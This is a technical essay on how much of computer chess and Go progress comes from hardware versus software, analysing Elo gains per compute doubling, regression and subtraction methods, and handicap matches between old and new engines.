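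In recent versions of Stockfish, the search tree even grows more slowly as it gets deeper. In a single search from the starting position, Stockfish 18 needed about 160 times as many nodes to go from depth 10 to 20, but only 10 times as many to go from 20 to 30. A doubling of compute probably remained worth so much because each extra ply takes relatively few additional nodes. The programmer Ed Schröder, discussing Kaufman's figures, attributed it to the effective number of branches per position falling from 3 or 4 to below 2 over about twenty years.

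An extra ply adds less strength as the search gets deeper. In Stockfish's own tests, a search of 8 plies beat a search of 7 by 191 points, while 18 plies beat 17 by only 52. A plausible explanation, from a contributor to a 2026 discussion, is that a deeper search helps only when it changes the engine's choice of move. Such changes get rarer with depth. At shallow depths an extra ply often reveals that a move loses a piece, but by 30 plies the engine has usually already found a good move.

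More search can't fully make up for a bad evaluation. At the 2011 world championship, the engine Jonny ran on more than 800 cores and regularly reached 40 plies, compared with just over 20 on an ordinary PC. According to the Diep programmer, Jonny still lost a game by castling to the wrong side, a mistake that a better evaluation would have prevented. By the rule of 70 points per doubling, nine doublings should have added 630 points to a rating of about 2950. Nobody measured the actual gain, and one game is weak evidence, but the rule looks doubtful at that scale.

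The last cause is a limit on how well anyone can play. An engine that already finds a perfect move nearly every time can't gain much from more compute, and in chess draws bring that limit closer, as in Regan's example of a rating ceiling. More generally, if the weaker engine never wins and draws a fraction *D* of its games, the stronger engine scores 1 − D/2, and the Elo gap between them is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1 - D/2}{D/2}$$

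The Elo gap between two engines is at most 147 points if 60% of their games are draws, and at most 38 if 89% are. According to rebel13.nl, 89% of 402 games from the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship were draws. Engines there run on powerful machines with long time limits. In CCRL's slower games, the draw rate was 63% among engines rated above 3200 and 75% among those above 3300.

In a checkers match between two top programs, Cake beat Kingsrow by three wins to one, with 620 draws. That is an Elo gap of about 1 point, and with so many draws, a doubling of compute could hardly have made it much larger.

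### Fitting a curve

On the simplest curve, every doubling of compute adds the same amount of strength. This works over two or three doublings, which is enough for most practical questions, but fails over ten.

Laskos proposed a power law instead. If an engine has *t* seconds per move, doubling its time gains

$$100 \times t^{-0.15}$$

points. That gives 100 points at one second a move, 67 at 15 seconds and 46 at three minutes, the pace of serious tournament games. Each doubling is then worth 2^(−0.15), or 90%, of the one before. Gains that shrink by a constant percentage have a finite sum, so the formula implies a ceiling. Starting from one second a move, unlimited time would add 100/(1 − 0.90), or roughly 1,000 points.

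The estimated ceiling on Komodo's strength depends on the choice of curve. If its gains kept shrinking by 14% per doubling, the next two doublings would add 44 and 38 points, and the total gain beyond the longest limit that fastgm tested would be about 320 points. Another forum contributor fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the same data. It gives 33 and 20 points for the next two doublings and a total of about 100. Both curves fit the eight measurements reasonably well, and only longer matches that take a great deal of computing time could distinguish between them.

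If rating follows a double logarithm of compute, the gain from each doubling shrinks more slowly. The rating rises with the logarithm of the number of doublings, so the twentieth doubling adds about half as much as the tenth, and there is no ceiling. Fitted to Houdini's first rung, with doublings counted from a single node, this form predicts a gain of about 160 points at the top rung, where the actual gain was 79. Counting from a different starting point would improve the fit, but it would also add a free parameter, so the better fit would be weak evidence for the form.

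### Is the flattening in the engines or in the scale?

Because of draws, the gain in Elo can shrink even when the gain in skill doesn't. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, gave an example in the discussion of Kaufman's figures. One engine wins 9.9% of its games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest. Another wins 10.9% and loses 1.1%. Both score 54.9%, a lead of about 34 Elo points, but the second engine loses around ten times as often. Another contributor, Sven Schüle, replied that the two cases differ in only 20 games out of 1,000, and that two players who nearly always draw are about equal. As with the choice between Elo and WILO, which view is right depends on the purpose.

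Muller's remedy was to start games from positions close to winning for one side, and Stockfish's developers have run matches that show what difference this makes. Stockfish 17 kept a fixed limit while Stockfish 14 got more and more time, once with an opening set of mostly balanced positions and once with positions where one side starts with an advantage. Each match had tens of thousands of games. The developers also calculated a normalised rating from pairs of games, in which each engine plays both sides of one opening. It ignores pairs that finish level and compares the pairs one engine won with those it lost. The table shows what each doubling gained for Stockfish 14:

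| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo, balanced openings | Elo, unbalanced openings | Normalised, balanced | Normalised, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds (average of two doublings) | 49 | 62 | 66 | 72 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| 60 to 240 seconds (average of two doublings) | 26 | 38 | 52 | 61 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 42 | 53 | 48 |

Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds in the first two rows and 60 in the last two. From balanced openings, the ordinary Elo gain fell from 49 points to 12, while the normalised gain from the same games fell from 66 to 53. Most of the decline in the first column therefore comes from draws. In the final match from balanced openings, 92% of the game pairs finished level.

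But some flattening remains on every measure. The normalised gain with unbalanced openings still fell by a third. In Stockfish's depth tests, the normalised value of an extra ply fell from 289 at depth 9 to 105 at depth 18. Go has almost no draws, yet its curves also flatten. Houdini's gains were already dropping fast near the bottom of its ladder, at around 1300 to 2000 points, where engines blunder too often for draws to matter much. Diminishing returns are therefore real at the weak end, although near the top, with balanced openings, they are mostly a product of the scale.

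This explains why current estimates for the best engines differ so much. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (March 2026), Uri Blass wrote that top engines gain "almost 0" from a doubling of speed. Another contributor answered that if this were true, testers could halve the time repeatedly without any loss of strength. An estimate in *Multi-Threading at Root* (2025) put the gain at 50 to 80 points, probably near the low end. In the Stockfish project's tests, 20% more time gained Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, 29 points. A 20% increase is about a quarter of a doubling, so the gain is roughly 110 points per doubling, not far below the figure for Stockfish 5 in the same series.

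Each of these figures can be right under some conditions. Blass's figure fits long games from the normal starting position, and the Stockfish figure applies to the project's own test conditions. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), the rating gap between versions also shrinks as the time limit gets longer. Stockfish 18 was 424 points ahead of Stockfish 10 at the index's short time limit, 305 at the long one and 272 at the very long one.

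In a discussion of fastgm's ladder, Laskos predicted that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800 a doubling would gain Komodo nothing, and that it would draw every game against itself. By November 2020 Stockfish 12 was rated about 3700 at blitz on eight processors and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. But Laskos then wrote in *Doubling of time control* that the gain from a doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating method treats draws, and that he would no longer quote a single number for it. He argued that even perfect play has no fixed rating. An engine that looked up every position in a complete table would never lose, but it might only draw with weak opponents that a less perfect engine would beat by setting traps, and so be rated lower.

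## Attribution by subtraction and by regression

Estimating hardware's share of progress from the rating gain per doubling of computing power also requires the number of doublings and the total rating gain. Grace multiplied the gain per doubling by the number of doublings, subtracted the product from the total, and credited the rest to software. This method attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware. Thompson and colleagues instead fitted a line through the ratings and computing power of many programs, and found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go. Because explained variation is not a share of progress, these percentages are not directly comparable with Grace's.

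### Subtracting what hardware should have bought

Grace started from the recorded total gain and the well-known rough pace of hardware improvement. If programs generally ran on up-to-date machines, software progress is the total gain minus the gain from hardware.

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The gain from doubling the hardware was harder to estimate. The old estimates from Belle and from Levy and Newborn applied mainly to programs rated below 2000, so Grace also used the Swedish list's change of computer in 2008, which raised the average program by 120 points. CCRL's ratings for versions of Rybka suggested about 30 points for moving to a 64-bit system and 30 to 60 for each of the two doublings in the number of cores. These add up to 90 to 150 points, leaving 0 to 30 of the 120 for the doubling of clock speed. Chess forums gave a higher estimate for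 speed, about 60 points per doubling, and about 40 for doubling the processors. Grace called the estimates very noisy, but consistent with hardware having produced "approximately half" of all progress.

The arithmetic behind such a share is

$$\text{hardware share} = \frac{\text{Elo per doubling} \times \text{doublings per year}}{\text{total Elo gained per year}}$$

Half of 50 points is 25 a year. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, a doubling must be worth 50 points to give that result. If it doubled every 18 months, 37.5 points are enough. The table shows how far the share moves with other values, keeping the total at 50 points a year:

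| Elo per doubling | Hardware's share, doubling every 2 years | Hardware's share, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 133% |

A hardware share of 133% would mean that forty years of programming had made chess programs worse, so at least one of the inputs in that cell must be wrong.

Estimates of the rating gain from doubling computing speed differ. According to the blog post *the new chess world champion* (2014), people used to think a doubling was worth 50 points, but by 2014 the estimate was closer to 30. The post applies an average of 50 points to the doublings since Kasparov's defeat and gets 450 points in 18 years. At 30 points per doubling, the gain would have been 270. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule from the Stockfish project in which a rating gain of ΔE is equivalent to a speedup by a factor of exp(ΔE/143),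 which makes a doubling worth 143 × ln 2, or 99 points.

Both can be right for different engines, since a doubling adds less strength to a stronger engine. A single value for four decades is therefore a compromise, and 50 points is probably too low for the 1980s, when programs were weak. The estimate of half would then understate hardware's share in those years.

The assumption that machines are up to date can lead to the opposite error, understating software's contribution. The leaders on the Swedish list gained 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007 without changing machines. Subtracting 25 points a year for hardware would have left 13 for software, about a third of its real contribution. The hardware gain then came all at once in 2008, with a new machine. From the end of 2001 to the end of 2008, the top rating rose by 529 points. If the leader gained the same 120 points from the new machine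 as the average program did, hardware accounted for only 23% of that rise.

Go programs gained about one stone a year in total, or roughly 100 points on the European scale. At 100 points per doubling of computing power, the gain in the middle of the range, a doubling every two years (the pace of Moore's law) would contribute 50 points a year, or half. Go programs' computing power grew faster than that because programmers moved to bigger machines as well as newer ones. AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, the computing power of Go programs roughly doubled every year from 1990. At 100 points per doubling, that would account for nearly the whole stone a year and leave almost nothing for Monte Carlo tree search, which had plainly helped. The gain per doubling must therefore have been well below 100 over much of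 that range.

Across the six fields in the 2013 study, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which puts hardware's share of the combined gains between a half and two thirds. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this estimate "with low confidence". Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that such estimates mostly require a lot of judgement. They also repeat Grace's warning to treat the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to study and measure problems where progress is fast.

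Subtraction also gives no separate figure for data. "Software" is whatever remains after subtracting the hardware estimate, including the effects of opening books, endgame tables, training games and any drift in the rating scale.

### Fitting a line through the record

Thompson and colleagues had both a rating and a compute figure for 31 chess programs and 104 Go programs. For each game, they fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the average rating difference that goes with ten times as much compute.

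| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in compute | 242 | 246 |
| The same, per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Growth in compute, in powers of ten per year | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Elo gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |

R² is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for. It would be 1 if every program lay exactly on the line and 0 if the line were no better than guessing the average rating for each program. In a 2021 version of the study, Thompson and colleagues used R² to attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to compute and the other 12% to everything else, such as algorithmic improvements that don't depend on compute. MIT News went further and reported that computing power explains between 49 and 94 percent of "improvements" in the five fields the team studied, with Go at 49%.

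For chess, "computing power" means positions searched per second. That is the product of the machine's speed and the program's efficiency, so faster code counts as better hardware. By this measure, Osterlund doubled an engine's computing power by converting it from Java to C++ on the same computer. The measure also understates the hardware used by programs that evaluate positions slowly. AlphaZero would appear to have had about 900 times less computing power than the Stockfish it beat.

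Thompson and colleagues found the number of positions per second for 35 of their 46 chess programs and estimated it for eight more from search depth or the processor's instructions per second. Depth is a poor stand-in for hardware because better pruning also lets a program search deeper. An improvement in pruning, which is algorithmic, would therefore appear in the data as faster hardware.

The Go measure is cleaner because it is the number of floating-point operations per second that the processors can perform, which better code does not increase. But it is a theoretical maximum, so it is a poor guide to how well a program used its machine. Neither measure includes training compute.

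### Why explained variation is not a contribution

Ratings and computing power both rose for sixty years, so either one will predict the other well, whatever caused the rise. Programmers' knowledge also grew, and a yearly index of it, if one existed, would presumably fit the ratings well too. In the chess data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in computing power.

R² also depends on the form of the equation. In the 2021 version, Thompson and colleagues also fitted the logarithm of strength. This lowered R² for chess from 0.88 to 0.80. For Go, with five more programs, R² rose from 0.48 to 0.77. R² therefore can't be read as the share of progress due to compute, because a change of scale would then have made compute much more important in Go.

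A better estimate multiplies the effect of compute by its growth. In chess, compute grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year and each power of ten went with 242 points, so compute accounts for 0.14 × 242 = 34 of the 37.6 points gained per year, or 90%. In Go the sum is 0.29 × 246 = 71 of 84 points, or 85%, although R² is only 0.49. (The Go sum is rougher, because the rating trend starts in the 1970s and the compute data in 1990.)

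This sum does measure a contribution, but its accuracy depends on the slope of 242. A tenfold increase in chess compute took about seven years on average. In that time the programs gained about 270 points from all causes, including better search, better evaluation and better books. The slope is close to that total because the regression has only one explanatory variable, so the slope includes the effects of nearly everything else that improved at the same time.

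The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute truly adds *b* points, and everything else adds *s* points a year at a steady rate. If compute grows by *g* powers of ten a year and the year accounts for a proportion *r* of the variation in compute, the fitted slope will be about

$$b + s \times \frac{r}{g}$$

For chess, r/g is 0.88/0.14, or 6.3 years. The table gives the slope for three different histories of computer chess, each with the same total progress of 37.6 points a year:

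| True gain per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from everything else | Slope the regression would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 23.6 | 248 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 260 |

The actual slope was 242, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 16, which is compatible with all three rows. Even if compute had contributed nothing, the regression would have shown a slope of about 236, and the calculation would still have attributed nearly 90% of the progress to compute.

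Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced the same problem with image-recognition programs and included both year and compute in one equation, so that the year term could capture improvements that came with time and not with compute. This would be difficult for chess because only about 12% of the variation in compute is independent of the year. Including the year would make the standard error on the compute slope roughly three times as large, and 31 programs are too few to make up for that.

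Another remedy is to regress the change in rating between successive programs on the change in compute, which removes the steady trend that both share. Thompson and colleagues do this in an appendix. The chess slope fell from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55, so the data are consistent with a slope anywhere from about zero to 200. The Go slope fell only from 246 to 209. With these lower slopes, compute accounts for about 35% of the yearly rating gain in chess and 72% in Go.

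The chess figure of 93 is probably too low. It equals 28 points per doubling, while Kaufman's Komodo comparison gave 71 at the slower time limit. Several of the chess compute figures are also estimates, and taking differences magnifies errors in the data, which pulls the slope towards zero. Still, the drop shows that much of the apparent precision of the original slope came from the shared trend.

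Erdil and Besiroglu also deal with the overlap between causes, where hardware and algorithms together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. They use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. In the earlier example with four invented ratings, new hardware added 500 points to the old engine and 700 to the new one, an average of 600 points, or 46% of the 1,300-point rise. New algorithms added 600 or 800 points, an average of 700, or 54%. The shares sum to 100%, but averaging can't correct errors in the estimated effects.

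### Do engineers' own tests settle the matter?

Thompson and colleagues knew that a correlation between two rising series doesn't establish a cause, so they rely on evidence from outside the regression, from engineers who tested the effect of more compute directly. In their main example, the US weather agency NOAA prepares to buy a faster computer by running a forecast for longer than it could in daily use, to see how much accuracy the faster machine would add. They also argue that owners would hardly have spent millions of dollars on these machines if compute did not improve results. They admit that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because the computers used for it have since become cheaper.

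For chess and Go, there is little doubt about the direction of causation, because matches between copies of one engine with different amounts of time show that compute adds strength. The spending shows only that the owners expected a benefit. A test that finds some benefit does not confirm a slope of 242, because that requires tests that measure the same quantity as the regression.

Some experiments support the regression's slope. The Deep Blue team, while planning the hardware to beat Kasparov, expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, which Thompson and colleagues cite as similar to their own figure. Kaufman's 71 points per doubling comes to 236 per tenfold increase. Since computing power grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, these values give 28 and 33 points a year, or 74% and 88% of the total yearly gain. The regression's slope may therefore be roughly right, but the evidence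 for it comes from the experiments. Kaufman's figure also comes from one modern engine, and applying it to programs from 1957 onwards is a large extrapolation.

Even if the slope were correct, the 90% would not be hardware's share, because faster code also raises the number of positions searched per second. Nor can the 90% hold for every period. On CCRL's list, software alone gained about 37 points a year between 2006 and 2013, as much as the yearly average from all causes in the 62-year record. A single line through the whole record hides such differences.

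The split also depends on how compute's contribution is defined. Thompson and colleagues count an algorithm that helps only on a fast machine as a gain from computing power, which is reasonable, but other researchers would credit the programmer. The forum post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* separates improvements that would have helped on the old machines from adaptations to new ones, and argues that most measures of software progress mix the two in proportions that depend on the test computer. In the invented example, hardware gets 500 or 700 points depending on the definition.

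### Why Go can have a lower R² and a large compute effect

A new method can lower R² without reducing what compute contributes. Imagine six Go programs. Three use an old method and run on machines of speed 1, 10 and 100, with ratings of 1000, 1250 and 1500. The other three use a new method that adds 600 points on any machine. Ten times as much compute is always worth exactly 250 points. The result of fitting one line through all six depends on which machines the new programs run on:

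| Speeds of the new programs' machines | Their ratings | Fitted Elo per tenfold increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 100 | 1600, 1850, 2100 | 250 | 0.32 |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | 1850, 2100, 2350 | 414 | 0.71 |

In the first row, R² is low but the slope is exactly right. In the second, the new method arrived together with faster machines, so the slope includes part of the method's gain and is wrong by 164 points, even though R² is more than twice as high.

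Progress in Go did come in jumps of this kind. According to Thompson and colleagues, it was slow from 1986 until Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, and AlphaGo added neural networks about a decade later. Two programs on equally fast machines could therefore be hundreds of points apart if one was older. Go programs were typically about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 for chess programs.

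Some of that scatter comes from how playing strength and compute were measured. The Go ratings are mostly converted from ranks and handicaps, which adds noise, and some programs ran on clusters, where extra processors help less than their total speed suggests. Both would lower R² even without new methods, so the 51% that compute leaves unexplained is not a measure of algorithmic progress either.

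The year also explains less of the variation in compute among Go programs (74%) than among chess programs (88%), which leaves more independent variation for estimating the effect of compute. This is probably one reason why the Go slope barely changed when Thompson and colleagues removed the common trend, while the chess slope fell by more than half.

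## Matches between old and new engines at unequal compute

When engines from different years play each other, the tester chooses the hardware for each, so the shared upward trend that confounds the regressions does not affect the comparison. The tester can also slow the newer engine down, or give the older one more time, until the match is even. The size of that handicap is the compute-equivalent gain.

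### Christiano's three factors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such an experiment in July 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of it. He divided progress among three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

Testers can compare two engines from very different years, both close to the best of their time, in two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on the hardware of its day, and testers measure how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on its own hardware, and testers measure how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute.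 Better software alone is therefore worth a factor of 100. Better software and its adaptation to the new hardware are together worth a factor of 10,000, so adaptation accounts for the other factor of 100.

The first match probably understates software progress, because programmers have mostly stopped trying to write the best engine for a slow computer. Christiano suggested using whichever modern engine plays best on tiny machines.

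The default pair was Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, and a recent Stockfish. Christiano wanted the new engine to have only as much memory as the old machine, and a third engine to check the results. He also wanted the test to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluations if producing them took more computing than a team in 1995 could have afforded, or at least to measure their effect. He was trying to estimate the returns to human research, and much of the value of these components comes from large computers.

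Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who had run related tests the year before, suggested testing all four combinations of a 1997 and a 2021 engine on a 1997 and a 2021 PC. Hippke expected about 70% of the progress to come from algorithms and 30% from compute. Stockfish had gained about 700 points in eight years, and Hippke estimated that hardware had added 375 points over a similar period, at 70 per doubling. But 375 points corresponds to 5.4 doublings, or about 40-fold hardware growth, and Hippke's comment gives the growth as 400-fold. Growth of 400-fold would have added about 605 points, making the split 54% algorithms and 46% compute. Another commenter pointed out that the 700 points came from matches between Stockfish versions, which exaggerate gains.

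### Old and new versions on one machine

The best-known comparison predates Christiano's proposal. In 2010 Bob Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, tested its 1995 version (10.18) and its then-current version (23.4) on the same hardware. Each played thousands of games against a set of other engines, which avoids the inflated rating gaps that come from testing an engine against its own versions. The new version came out 360 points ahead.

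To estimate hardware's contribution, Hyatt compared the old version's speed on two machines. It had examined about 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Hyatt estimated 30 million on a six-core Intel i7, a 1,500-fold speedup that he cut to about 1,200 because extra cores search less efficiently. Running the old version at half speed lowered its rating by about 75 points in early results. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, rounds these figures to a thousandfold speedup and 80 points per doubling, which gives 800 points from hardware. Hardware's share of the 1,160 points is then 69%. Hyatt doubted that 1995 Crafty on a 1995 machine was 1,100 points weaker than 2010 Crafty on a 2010 machine, but expected the ratio to hold.

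Another chess programmer concluded from the same test that software had contributed more than hardware. Rybka 4, the best engine of 2010, was over 300 points above Crafty on the rating lists, so software as a whole had gained about 677 points (377 in an interim result, plus 300). At 60 points per doubling, that equals 11.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2,500, compared with 1,500 for hardware. Hyatt answered that nobody knew where Rybka's lead came from, and that it might reflect a flaw in Crafty or a better use of new hardware.

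Both sides were partly right, but the proposed correction is incomplete. If Crafty also trailed the best engine of 1995, part of Rybka's lead over it in 2010 reflects that earlier gap rather than progress since then. Hyatt's two-thirds figure is best read as a result for Crafty alone.

The same argument had already come up in *Hardware vs Software*, where Hyatt called hardware the dominant factor. Hyatt's Blitz programs went from about 1 position a second in 1970 to 1,000 on a Cray supercomputer in 1980, and by the time of the discussion an eight-core machine examined 20 million. If each ply multiplies the work by six, the 20,000-fold speedup since 1980 adds about 5½ plies of search depth. Another tester had just run a match on equal hardware in which Deep Fritz 11 beat Deep Fritz 8 by 31½ to 8½, a software gain of about 228 rating points.

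Laskos found an even larger software gain for the 2000s. Houdini 1.5 and Shredder 9 played 3,200 games on the same machine at a twentieth of a second per move, with 1 megabyte of memory for storing positions already searched. Laskos chose fast games to imitate normal ones on a machine 12 to 14 years old. Houdini scored 95.9%, a lead of 546 points. Shredder 9 was about 20 points stronger than the top engine of 2002, so Laskos estimated that software gained 566 points in nine years, compared with 300 to 350 from hardware.

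Hull, in *harware vs software advances*, objected that nobody had tuned Shredder for modern processors. If a rewritten Shredder ran twice as fast, part of the gain attributed to software in the match would have come from hardware. Other contributors mentioned newer compilers, which translate the same program into faster machine code, and processor instructions that older engines never used. Laskos eventually allowed for a speedup of 80% over the ten years, worth about 70 points, and lowered the estimate of software's contribution from 60 to 55 points a year, against 35 for hardware. The objection was sound, but the correction reduced software's share only from 63% to 61%.

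### Handicap matches

The smartphone match that Regan cites was Albert Silver's test of a claim by two strong players that chess engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the new engine on a phone against Shredder, a top engine of 2006, running on a four-core i7. He timed how long Komodo took to search 20 plies from the starting position on each machine, and the phone was about 50 times slower.

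On equal hardware, the two engines are about 500 points apart on rating lists. Shredder's fiftyfold speed advantage amounts to 5.6 doublings, so each doubling would have had to add about 89 points to close the gap. Kaufman measured about 70 points per doubling for Komodo in slower games, which is consistent with the phone's easy win.

*Some fun with Komodo 8* reports a test in which Shredder 6, a leading engine of 2002, played about evenly with Komodo 8 when both searched 10 plies. To reach that depth, Shredder examined an average of 2.33 million nodes per move and Komodo 64,000, a ratio of about 36, which the tester rounded to 40. Shredder also took twice as long per node, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 80 times over twelve years. Ten plies is a shallow search by modern standards, so the factor might be different in serious games.

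The largest handicap was in a match that the tester Roman Zhukov reported in 2020, replying to Drost (2020) in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*. It paired a Stockfish version from that April with Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, each on one core of the same PC. Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move, and Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move. Stockfish won 52 of the 100 games, drew 37 and lost 11.

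Stockfish used 9 seconds a game on average and Fruit used 10,292, so Fruit had about 1,100 times as much time. Fruit also searched about 1,500 times as many nodes, 275 million per move against Stockfish's 187,000. Stockfish's score corresponds to a lead of 151 Elo points, though with only 100 games the true lead is probably somewhere between 100 and 210. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore well above 1,100-fold. This version of Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation function, so neural networks did not contribute to the result.

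At three minutes a move, 187,000 nodes per move is about 1,000 nodes a second. Zhukov noted that in 1975 a program called Chess 4 searched about 700 a second on a CDC 6600 supercomputer. The nodes are not equivalent, because a modern engine chooses them much more carefully, but the match was meant to measure that improvement.

### Deep Blue and the 486

Deep Blue is a fixed benchmark for matches at unequal compute because it beat the world champion with an unusual amount of hardware. IBM built it from 30 connected computers, each with a 120 MHz processor, and 480 chips designed only for chess. A common PC at the time had one 300 MHz Pentium II. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, or about 400,000 per chip. AI Impacts notes that it played Kasparov at standard tournament time limits, so its extra compute came from hardware rather than longer thinking time.

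In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still reach Kasparov's level with a modern algorithm. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet written the right software. Hippke played 10,000 games between Stockfish 8 and slower copies of itself, along with older engines to anchor the scale, varying the number of nodes and keeping memory fixed. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert node counts to processor speeds, and processor speeds to years.

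Stockfish 8's rating dropped to 2850, the same as Kasparov's, at 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 100 MHz 486, released in 1994, ran about 70 million. On this estimate, an ordinary PC with software as good as Stockfish 8 could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

The weakest step is the link between machine and human ratings, but an error there would have a limited effect. In Hippke's data, Stockfish 8 was rated 3407 at full speed and 2831 after ten halvings. Near Kasparov's level, each halving lowered the rating by 120 to 160 points, so an error of 150 points in the human scale would move the answer by about one halving, or roughly two years of hardware progress.

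The dating of old machines matters about as much. Hippke repeated the analysis a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using speeds measured by running Stockfish 8 on old PCs. This moved the date when Stockfish 8 would have passed the best humans from 1994 to about 1997. The engines people actually had reached that level about eight years later, around 2005, when Shredder 9 passed the best humans on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. Stockfish 8 also needed little hardware. It examined 127,000 positions a second on a 1999 Pentium III, about 1/1,600 of Deep Blue's rate.

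Neural-network engines do worse on old machines. By Hippke's estimate, Leela Chess Zero reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute for the same strength. Some older machines could not run the larger networks.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Christiano's second match, with the old engine on new hardware, was harder to set up because early versions of Fritz don't work with modern testing software. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a family of engines that was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a 2021 version of Stockfish.

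A run of 1,000 straight losses gives only a lower bound on the rating gap. If Rebel could draw three games in every thousand on average, it would lose 1,000 in a row less than 5% of the time, so the gap was probably more than about 1,130 points. That bound is about equal to the gap between Rebel's rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13's rating of 3544 on a modern PC, even though Rebel ran on a much faster machine in this match. The short games may explain why the gap didn't shrink, since differences between engines tend to be larger at fast time limits.

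Hippke also compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released about eight years later. Hippke chose a good processor costing less than $1,000 from each period, an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 and an AMD 5950X for 2021. Stockfish searched about 10 million nodes a second on the Intel and 78 million on the AMD, about 8 times as many. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Giving it 8 times as much compute narrowed the rating gap by 189 points. All games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and neither engine had an opening book or endgame tables.

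Hippke divided the 189 points by the total gap between the versions, which was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

But the 379 points do not include any hardware progress, because CCRL gives every engine the playing compute of the same i7-4770K. They are the software gain alone, and the hardware gain has to be added to get the total:

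$$\frac{189}{379 + 189} = 33\%$$

With the team's figure of 631, which self-testing inflates, the share falls to 23%. Hippke's 50% therefore becomes a third.

Measured in doublings of compute instead of Elo, the new hardware was worth three (a factor of 8) and the new software five (a factor of 32), so hardware contributed three of the eight, or 38%. This figure is probably more reliable than the Elo-based one, because the two Elo numbers don't fit together well. If three doublings closed 189 of the 379 points, the other two must have closed 190, which would make each of them worth more than each of the first three. In the ladders for other engines, later doublings are worth less than earlier ones.

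*Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022) relayed a similar estimate for a longer period from a Stockfish maintainer. Stockfish 2 on a top 2010 processor would need more than 4,000 times as long as a 2022 version on a top 2022 processor to produce equally strong analysis. The maintainer credited a factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware, so hardware accounts for 28% of the gain, measured in doublings of speed.

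All of these results come from one project, Stockfish, which improved unusually fast. Houdini was stronger than Stockfish in 2013, so the best available engine improved less than Stockfish did, and hardware accounted for a somewhat larger share of the field's overall progress.

### The answer at 1995 strength and at modern strength

Hippke also supplied the data for the pair Christiano had asked about, Fritz and Stockfish 8. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because its evaluation is hand-written, so training compute would not affect the result. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute. With modern hardware instead, it could have won for well under a thousandth. The first saving is 5.6 doublings and the second at least 10, so hardware's share of the combined improvement at the 1995 level is at least 64%.

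Christiano then asked about reaching the 2015 level of play. Software looks far more important by this measure, because the old algorithms can't reach that level with any realistic amount of compute. For questions about how fast AI might improve, Christiano preferred the first comparison. If one chess project had obtained twenty years of software progress overnight, it could have competed with the leader while spending about one-fiftieth as much.

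One reply to Christiano suggested a simple model that would produce this reversal. Suppose that rating rises with the double logarithm of compute and also rises steadily with time as software improves. If compute grows exponentially, then with all the constants left out, the rating after time *t* is

$$\log(\log e^t) + t = \log t + t$$

and it rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term is hardware's contribution, which shrinks every year, and the second is software's, which doesn't. Hardware dominates early and software later, even if programmers and chip makers work at the same pace throughout. The replier offered this only as a reading of the graph, and the Houdini ladder does not fit a double logarithm very well.

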